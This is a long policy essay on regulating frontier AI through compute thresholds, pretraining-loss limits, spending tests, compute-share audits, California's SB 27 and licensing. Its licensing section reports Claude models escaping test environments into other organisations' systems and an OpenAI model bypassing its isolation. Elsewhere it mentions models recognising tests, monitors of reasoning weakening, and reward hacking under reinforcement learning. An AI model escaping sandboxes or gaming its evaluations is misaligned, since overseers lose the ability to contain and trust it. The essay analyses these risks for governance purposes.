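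The value of e may not stay constant either. Patel and Han note that pretraining gains could stall if laboratories run short of new text and synthetic data proves a poor substitute. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish thinks capabilities may instead improve faster, even if training runs hardly grow, as AI systems take over more of the research into algorithms.

### What Anthropic disclosed

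Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which suggests that the drift is large in practice. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in an article on pacing AI development. He credited rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the total includes post-training. Anthropic therefore did not reach the figure by leaving out reinforcement learning.

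Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to the post that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations, since it covers only "most" models. In that case Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under SB 53 because of its largest models, but its duty to publish information about each new frontier model would not extend to the others.

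McCandlish said that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had already left one incident, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, outside regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers. The lower threshold would cover many of the models that 10²⁶ misses, but a tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of gains at a sixfold yearly rate.

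The errors in outside estimates of Anthropic's compute are also relevant to Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can check compute. Analysts can often see how many chips a company has or how much it spends, but they can't work out the size of a single training run from either. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million, less than one day of that spending. The company can spend the rest on serving customers, running experiments and generating data.

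Willison (2025) recorded an earlier correction, from March 2025, in which Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A chip provider or an inspector with access to usage records can probably still check training compute from outside, but such checks have worked badly for everyone else.

### Ability gained after pretraining

Legislators could keep lowering the threshold to account for better pretraining. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued in 2025 that this would probably not be enough, because an operation can add far more ability in one stage of training than in another.

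Its main example is reasoning training, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem in many steps. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had received such training. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that spending the same compute on further pretraining would barely have changed the scores. These were informed guesses, since OpenAI had not published the compute figures and Epoch AI could not be sure that o1 was built on GPT-4o.

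A second case is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. A developer that pretrained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and then did the same would use 9.6 × 10²⁴ in total, still below the EU's threshold.

Cumulative counting may partly correct this over time. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a stage that starts at a tenth of pretraining catches up with it in about half a year. It then adds substantially to the total and can push a model over the threshold. The total therefore understates capability most when a technique is new and uses little compute. It will still understate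 capability later if an operation of reasoning training improves a model more than an operation of pretraining does, which Epoch AI thought possible.

Some relevant compute never enters the total. The EU leaves out the training of reward models, yet OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Synthetic data is also getting harder to define. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to generate practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. Counting only the operations used to generate the final text would miss much of that work.

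The last gap that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, compute used while a model runs, is even harder to capture. Part of o1's advantage came from reasoning longer before each answer. A model with 400 billion parameters needs roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ operations to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Reasoning a thousand times as long takes 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the 3.6 × 10²⁵ used to train the example model in the previous sections and too few for any training threshold to detect. The cost of each answer limits everyday use, but someone planning a single attack may need only a few good answers.

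Tools have a similar effect without adding training compute. Claude Code, for example, turns a Claude model into a more capable programming assistant by connecting it to outside software and databases. Epoch AI still expected the most capable models to come from the biggest spenders. It recommended that regulators combine compute with capability tests, or regulate companies or particular uses instead of individual models.

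### Too many models

A fixed threshold can also cover more models than a regulator can handle. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10²⁶ they forecast 45 to 148, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals. In April 2025, when they wrote, the public counts were about 30 models above 10²⁵ and about 2 above 10²⁶.

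They built the forecast in four steps:

1. They projected the total computing used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth in past training compute and a 3.4-fold estimate based on chip supply and investment, with three times as much weight on the second.
2. They assigned 40 per cent of the total to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.
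3. They divided that compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.
4. They set the size of the year's largest run at between 5 and 50 per cent of all training compute, then drew models at random in each size range until they had used up its share.

The third step explains why the count rises so fast. In the historical data, models in each tenfold range of training compute used about ten times as much compute in total as models in the range below. Each model also used about ten times as much, so the two ranges held similar numbers of models. When the largest run grows from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, the number of these ranges above 10²⁵ rises from one to two, and roughly twice as many new models cross the threshold each year.

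Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar conclusion. It projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and over 200 by the start of 2030. It counted a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, so a law that counts each version separately would cover more.

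More than a year and a half later, Kumar and Manning's first step looks sound. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, and because chips also improve, the number of operations the company buys has probably grown faster. Their second step looks doubtful, at least for Anthropic. At 2024 prices, a dozen runs of 10²⁶ operations would cost less than $1 billion, while the company spends nearly $10 billion a quarter. A few much larger runs could narrow the gap, but Anthropic seems unlikely to use 40 per cent of its compute to train the models it releases.

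Both forecasts started from outside estimates of training compute, and Anthropic says such estimates of its own models ran high. If estimates for other companies also ran high, fewer models exceed 10²⁶ than either forecast implied. This error affects the forecast for 10²⁵ less, because a model can fall well short of 10²⁶ and still exceed 10²⁵.

The number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP differs from the number the EU must supervise. Kumar and Manning point out that some developers will not offer their models in Europe, and that the Act may not cover image and video generators. But they did not count modified versions of existing models, some of which the Act could cover.

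### Thresholds that follow the largest run

Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. If the largest run had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁴. A later run of 10²⁷ operations would raise it to 10²⁶. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35. The yearly number stays fairly steady because the threshold always covers the same tenfold range of training compute below the largest run.

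A regulator could plan its staffing around such a number, but the rule would be awkward to operate. Someone would have to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret, and a competitor's announcement could change a developer's legal position. Legislators could fix the second problem by freezing the threshold on the day training starts.

A more basic weakness is that a relative threshold ignores efficiency. If the largest run used 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁶, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it, including some that advanced the frontier. One company's wasteful run could raise the threshold enough to exempt a more efficient rival. The threshold would also rise over time, while the compute needed to reproduce any particular dangerous ability would fall.

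### Whether to keep compute thresholds

The critics made their main arguments in 2024, before most of this evidence existed. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger models are always better and whether risk changes at any particular amount of compute. The same month, Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, argued in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk.

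Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised some relevant challenges but had misjudged what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. The reply is fair but incomplete. Scaling laws are smooth, so they give no reason to expect a sudden change in capability at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, but a threshold used as a first filter does not need one. Rules based on company size do not depend on a sudden change at $500 million in revenue either. Hooker also warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete, and events have given that criticism more support.

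Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, explained why this would happen in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. US banking law applies different rules to banks of different sizes, which distorts their choices, but banks generally still want to grow. Compute is a cost, so companies try to reduce it whether or not a law gives them another reason. Ball cited a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. Heim and Koessler had treated efficiency gains as gradual technical progress, distinct from evasion, but the distinction makes little difference to a regulator if the gains are sixfold a year.

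Ball concluded that a fixed threshold will eventually cover much of the industry, but that if governments raise it to follow the largest models, smaller companies will soon reach the same capabilities unregulated. Ball would have used compute at most to trigger reporting, and otherwise relied on existing law, voluntary standards and better guidance on testing.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argued that the thresholds would be hard to replace. Without compute as a first filter, a government would have to require dangerous-capability tests on every new model, which would burden start-ups far more than a high threshold does. Alternative measures, such as the number of users, mostly can't be known until after a model is released. The article also argued that companies were unlikely to train large models in secret, because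 few would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. To cover models like o1, it suggested that a law could count the compute used for reinforcement learning or at run time, or include any model that performs as well as those above the threshold.

This is a good argument for having a filter, but it assumed that new dangers would appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Anthropic's disclosure weakens that assumption. The article also set aside whether thresholds should rise or fall over time, and much of the disagreement depends on that question. Heim and Koessler list reasons for both. A threshold should rise with the largest models if it is meant to catch new dangers when they first appear, especially if tests show that the existing models are harmless. If it is meant to control a known danger, it should fall as reproducing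 that danger takes less compute. No single number can serve both purposes, so a law that aims at both also needs a capability test for models below the compute threshold.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

The argument reached the US Congress in October 2026. Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company spokesperson said the bill contained "sensible policies".

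David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked what appears to be the same draft on 17 October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his post saying that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies". But the bill treated models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, and Sacks predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he criticised the threshold again on 30 November, saying that it was about a hundred times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models and that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

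Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the comparison with 10²⁷. If models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, they were less than a factor of ten above 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁶ would look more lenient to start-ups, but it would have missed those models.

The word "eventually" is harder to dismiss. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that the threshold will cover many more models by 2028. McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. That answers the suspicion that Anthropic wrote the rule to spare itself, but not Sacks's point about fixed costs, since safety tests whose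 cost Anthropic would hardly notice could be a serious expense for a company that spent $7 million on training.

Adding a test based on company size would address most of that objection. Since June, Anthropic has recommended rules for large developers only, and SB 53 already uses a revenue test for its fuller duties. Under such a rule, a start-up could train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP without taking on the same duties as a large developer. But a small company with an unusually efficient method could build a dangerous model and remain exempt, and efficiency gains make this cheaper each year.

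## Limits on model loss, spending and shares of compute

As training becomes more efficient, the number of operations it uses becomes a worse guide to what a model can do. Companies, researchers and legislators have therefore proposed other quantities: how well a model predicts text, how much its developer spends, and what share of the developer's chips goes into building more capable models. Most of these proposals are meant both to select models for inspection and to slow AI development until people can oversee it better, which supporters call pacing.

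### Pretraining loss as a limit

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by pretraining loss and base shared safety standards on it. He published OpenAI's record of this loss as a first step, although it showed competitors where the company stood.

Pretraining loss is the prediction error that scaling laws describe. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. A tester gives the base model a passage and looks up, at each point, the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

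loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss.

OpenAI has tracked its models' loss since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured this loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, meaning it gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37 per cent. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of about 47 per cent.

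Davidmanheim's LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes the proposal's central passage. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to recognise tests more often and current methods of checking their behaviour to work less well. He therefore proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

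A limit on loss, unlike one on compute, isn't weakened by more efficient training. If a new method reaches the same loss with a sixth of the operations, the model can fall below a compute threshold, but a loss limit would still apply. Developers can also measure loss during pretraining and forecast it beforehand, so they would know when to stop.

Outsiders cannot yet check the figure, because OpenAI measures it on private code and an auditor would need access to the base model and a suitable test text. The Rupture Brief points out that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman mentions outside checks.

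The choice of 0.68 to 0.7 is also partly a guess. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss can show that a model is better in general, but a regulator worried about biological weapons would still have to test the model's skill in that area.

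### The sudden fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss data for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

At the earlier rate, a company whose model has a loss of 0.76 would take more than three years to reach 0.69. At the later rate it would take about five months, which is barely enough time to agree on a limit and not enough to invent a new way of monitoring models.

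The bend may partly reflect OpenAI catching up, which would be less alarming than a lasting acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had saved up and then used the larger clusters it already had. If so, the steep line might flatten again.

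Some of the bend could also be a measurement artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected this, partly because recent models train on more code and OpenAI tests them on code. Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Broader capability indexes did not bend in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use many tokens of output. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so it may not reflect how well the model sustains a long piece of work.

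### Comparing losses between companies

A common limit on loss requires comparable scores, which companies have not published. In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve but noted that each company tests its models on its own code. Some code is easier to predict, so a model with a loss of 0.8 at one company may be stronger or weaker than a model with the same loss at another.

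A second problem would remain even if everyone used the same text. Each developer has a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens, and a tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces gives the model more but easier predictions. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters:

| Model | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 250 | 0.90 | 225 |
| B | 300 | 0.80 | 240 |

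Model B has a lower loss per token but predicts the text worse. The total loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the whole passage, so a gap of 15 means that model A assigns it a probability e¹⁵, or about 3 million, times higher. A limit of 0.85 per token would stop the developer of model B but let the developer of model A, the better predictor, continue.

Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit on loss per token would restrict Anthropic first. Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not proposed a specific rule and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that the arithmetic is easy. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives 0.225 for model A and 0.240 for model B, which ranks them correctly.

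OpenAI's curve may need the same correction. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published figures do not account for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens and a higher loss per token. The figures may therefore hide some of the improvement between the two models, which would make the early part of the curve too flat and the change in 2026 look too sharp.

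Agreeing on a test text also seems manageable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset. The companies would then have to let that party measure their base models.

### What a limit on loss would miss

Pretraining loss excludes post-training by definition, so better adjustments for tokenizer differences can't account for it. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally. The Rupture Brief gives his figures for GPT-4o and o1, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the others.

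| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models differ by up to 22 points on the index, although their losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but the reasoning models o1 and o3 both score higher. Anthropic's 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models show the same effect on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses.

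The blog Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. This suggests that if companies had agreed in 2023 not to train models with a loss much below GPT-4's, OpenAI could still have released nearly everything it did until the end of 2025, including its first reasoning models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate the effect more systematically. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of each one's base model, correcting for tokenizers. He then fitted a line to predict each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of many benchmarks, from its base model's loss and release date. At equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved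 by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 per cent of the progress (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent) did not depend on lower loss.

If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, a limit on loss would roughly halve the pace of progress. The models he studied also came from companies that were free to improve pretraining, and a company that could not do so would put more effort elsewhere. But post-training might run out of gains without better base models. The fit is good, but it doesn't show how companies would respond to a limit they have never faced. Ivanov's analysis does help answer Ord's objection about code, because he got nearly the same result with web text and other material.

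Kaplan expects companies to respond by scaling up reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained this way can learn to score well in ways its developer did not intend. Larsen and colleagues accept that the gap is serious. They think post-training alone may be enough to turn existing base models into an AI system that does research better than any human. But they consider this a reason to add further limits, since a limit on pretraining would still slow one source of progress. That seems right as long as companies do not treat that limit as sufficient.

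A developer could also get around a limit on loss by making its model score worse without making it less capable. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing Z is infinite, although it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but subtler cases would be harder to detect, especially if a company changed its training objective or tokenizer for reasons that might be legitimate. Auditors would have to inspect the training methods and data, and sometimes train the model further to see whether hidden ability emerged.

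### Progress stored behind a limit

A limit on finished models still lets developers research better methods and save them until the limit ends. This stored progress, called overhang, can produce a sudden jump in capabilities. If algorithmic efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year during a one-year limit, a company can then use the same chips to do what would have required six times as many at the start.

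Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also raised this problem. Larsen and colleagues add that the stored methods may leak or be stolen, and a rival outside the agreement could then use them at once. If gw's account of OpenAI is correct, two years of research reached the company's models within a few months, so the steep fall in loss in 2026 is an example of overhang without regulation.

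Other ways of slowing development also leave companies able to speed up later. A company that moves chips from research to serving customers can move them back. A company that has to wait before using a new model in its research will have that model ready when the wait ends. Larsen and colleagues argue that overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the delay did good. Governments could use the delay to prepare, and could lift the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research into better pretraining methods, which would reduce the overhang but require someone to monitor experiments as well as large training runs.

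### Tests based on spending

Some rules set thresholds for the developer rather than the model. California's SB 53 already uses annual revenue to decide which companies owe its fuller duties. A newer Californian bill, SB 27, uses spending. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill applies to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

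Company-level tests are harder to avoid by redesigning a model. A developer that distils a large model into a smaller one, or trains in several stages, still has the same budget. These tests can also cover models that the company never releases. Spending is easier to check than the size of a single training run, because accountants already examine a company's total costs. A spending test can cover a well-funded laboratory with no product and therefore little revenue.

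A high spending limit keeps small firms out. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, $1 billion would pay for more than 140 training runs of 10²⁵ operations, so a start-up that made one such run would be far below the limit. The largest companies would find it hard to stay below it. Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure in 2026, so it would exceed the limit if 3 per cent of that went on frontier research, even before counting salaries.

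The difficult part is deciding which spending counts. Companies do not have to separate frontier research from other engineering in their accounts, and a developer near the spending threshold would have reason to classify its costs favourably or pay a partner to do some of the work. Lifland and colleagues worry about a weakness in SB 27, which counts only research spending on models above 10²⁵ operations. A company that did most of its research with smaller models might easily avoid the test. The spending test would then have the same weakness as the compute threshold it was supposed to supplement.

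### Auditing shares of compute

A spending test identifies large developers but does not slow them down, whereas limiting the share of their compute that goes into research would. Such a limit could cover pretraining, post-training and the experiments that produce better methods, so less unused research would build up than under a limit on model loss.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a first set of figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems themselves, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow down. It plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its internal risk teams, and to let them monitor these measures.

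Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how a company could report its allocation and how an auditor could check it:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip, the person or program responsible and, depending on the job, the model and data involved. Logs for internal AI agents also record any research jobs the agents start.
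2. It converts different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs, using both AI and human reviewers. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The company estimates idle chips separately.
3. It publishes the result, for example every two weeks, along with its methods, likely errors and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
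4. An outside auditor checks the report.

In their example, a company that is not trying to slow down uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 2 per cent to serve customers whose conversations it later uses for training. Serving other customers takes 19 per cent, safeguards and other research take 4 per cent each, and 7 per cent sits idle. Their proposed slowdown would cut the combined share for capabilities work from 66 per cent to 20 per cent.

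Dean and Larsen do not think these basic steps would withstand a company determined to mislead the auditor. They worry most about research on computers outside the audited system and research wrongly labelled as something else, both of which can happen without an outright lie. They claim that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even against such a company. That claim rests on an argument about a design, so it deserves less confidence than a result from a working audit. Small errors would also matter more under a tighter cap. If the cap were 20 per cent, a company that hid research using 6 per cent of its total compute could do nearly a third more research than the rules allowed.

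To discourage false reports, Dean and Larsen want companies to include the figures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures, where misstatements carry heavier liability. They also expect chief executives would check the figures more carefully if they had to vouch for them.

A cap on shares has another weakness, which better auditing cannot fix. It limits the proportion of compute used for research, but the amount can still grow. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and a 20 per cent cap makes it reduce research from 66 units to 20. If its total then grows fourfold in a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, research can use 80 units under the same cap, more than before the cap was imposed. To prevent this, a regulator would have to keep lowering the share or cap the amount directly.

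### California's SB 27

California's SB 27 would turn several of these ideas into law. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 7 December 2026, with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the advocacy groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project as sponsors. SB 27 is far more ambitious than SB 53, which mainly requires companies to disclose what they do.

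From 1 April 2027, the bill would let companies that meet the $1 billion and 10²⁵ tests use only a fixed percentage of their compute for frontier research and development, but it leaves the percentage blank. Frontier research and development includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research.

Companies would also have to wait before using a new model in their own research, but only if the model is above 10²⁵ operations. For a set time after the last change to the model's weights, a company could train and test it further, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security. The company could not let the model automate frontier research or use the model's outputs to substantially improve later models. The bill does not specify how long the wait would last. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar waiting period.

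The companies would publish monthly reports covering their models' abilities, how they allocate compute, and surveys of how much AI speeds up their employees' work. From July 2027, the governor's Office of Emergency Services could impose other limits on the pace of progress or require the companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. These adjustments would let the state offset growth in total compute.

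Some of the most detailed criticism comes from the bill's supporters. Lifland and colleagues, who advised the Secure AI Project on it, think it could optimistically gain about a year. Their main objection is that the cap and the delay exempt models below 10²⁵ operations. They think a new model just under that threshold could already outperform the older, larger models that the delay would allow. Whether it could depends on the length of the delay and the speed of progress. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it rises about 2.4-fold in six months, so a new model just below 10²⁵ would match a six-month-old model of about 2.4 × 10²⁵, but not one of 10²⁶. Closing that tenfold gap would take about 15 months. The exemption would therefore weaken a long delay more than a short one, and the problem would be worse if AI systems sped up algorithmic progress. Removing the exemption, as Lifland and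 colleagues recommend, would be safer.

The bill requires independent checks of the reports only from 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and until then the regulator would have no power to audit the companies itself. Companies could choose how to count operations, and those with a wide mix of chips could assign work to whichever chips produced the lowest research share. A company could also let a start-up do research with its newest model without delay, and benefit from the results without the work counting towards its own cap.

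Only the attorney general could enforce the law, through court orders and civil fines. The maximum fine would be $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, per violation per day. The bill leaves this percentage blank too, and a substantial percentage would make the fines a much stronger deterrent for a company the size of Anthropic.

In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill but says he would not have done so a year earlier, for fear that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively. He now considers that risk worth taking because AI systems may soon be able to improve themselves. Lifland and colleagues instead fear that the slowdown will be too small and begin too late.

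A federal law could also override it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when California's legislators began work on SB 27.

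## Licensing: permission to train, use or release a model

SB 27 would slow every very large developer by the same rule, whatever its latest model can do. Under a licensing system, an authority assesses each model or company individually and grants or refuses permission. Frontier AI has very little licensing of this kind. In the United States, most of what people call licensing either invites developers to show the government a model early or lets the government step in afterwards.

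### Forms of permission

The strength of a permission rule depends mainly on what happens while the authority does nothing.

| Form | What the company does | While the authority is silent | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | Reports a fact, such as a large training run | It may go ahead | EU AI Act, above 10²⁵ operations |
| Registration | Enters itself or its model on an official list | It may go ahead once the entry is complete | China's algorithm filing, as written |
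| Voluntary review | May offer a model for testing | It may go ahead | US Executive Order 14409 |
| Approval before release | Seeks consent for each model | It must wait | US drug approval |
| Approval before training | Seeks consent for a planned training run | It must wait | Only proposals |
| Company licence | Shows that it is fit to do this work at all | It must stay out | Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework |

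Many current proposals would instead let an agency block a model without making companies wait for approval. The difference matters most if the agency is short of staff, because a slow agency holds up the industry under an approval rule but lets every model through under a blocking power.

A company licence covers many models, so it costs less per model. The authority judges the developer's security, staff and procedures, which change more slowly than its products. But withdrawing the licence would close the business, so the authority may hesitate to do it over one bad model.

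### Why public release is late

Release is an easy stage to regulate because everyone can see it. But by then, a company's own engineers may have used the model for months, with access to the company's code and chips and its plans for the next model. Harm can also begin during testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed an internal mechanism for isolating it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). A licence that applies only to public release does not cover internal use or testing.

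An authority could require permission before a developer trains a model, uses it internally or releases it, and the authority would know more at each stage. Before training, it would have only plans and forecasts. Before internal use, it would have test results for the finished model. Before release, it would also have a record of how the model behaved inside the company, but the developer would already have taken some of the risk.

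Some reformers would require three to nine months of public use before a company may use a model in its own research. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that this would work, because public use may not reveal the risks of giving a model access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. He thinks evaluating models before internal use is more practical, but asks who would set the criteria, since a laboratory's own judgement may not be enough.

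### One application from start to finish

Suppose a law requires approval before release and a developer has finished a model with strong hacking skills. A complete approval procedure would have seven steps.

1. The developer applies. It identifies the exact version of the model, the safeguards around it and the kind of release it wants: to vetted partners, to the public through a hosted service, or as downloadable weights.
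2. It submits evidence, including its test results and an account of how it protects the weights. The agency or an outside tester repeats the most important tests.
3. The agency compares the evidence with a standard that it published in advance. The standard might be that the model, with its safeguards on, must not enable an unskilled person to break into a hospital's network.
4. It decides by a fixed deadline and gives written reasons.
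5. It may attach conditions, such as releasing the model to software defenders first, monitoring for misuse and reporting incidents.
6. If users defeat the safeguards a month later, the agency suspends the permission until the developer has repaired them.
7. The developer can appeal to a court or tribunal, which checks whether the agency applied the published standard to the evidence.

The version matters in the first step because developers keep training their models. A law has to define how large an update requires a new application, much as the EU had to define when a modified model becomes a new one.

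### When to refuse

An agency that wants to do more good than harm should refuse a model when

p × H > B

Here p is the probability that release will cause a serious harm, H is the size of that harm and B is the benefit of release. The two sides are equal when p = B / H. If the benefit is $50 million and the harm $100 billion, the break-even probability is

$50 million / $100 billion = 0.0005

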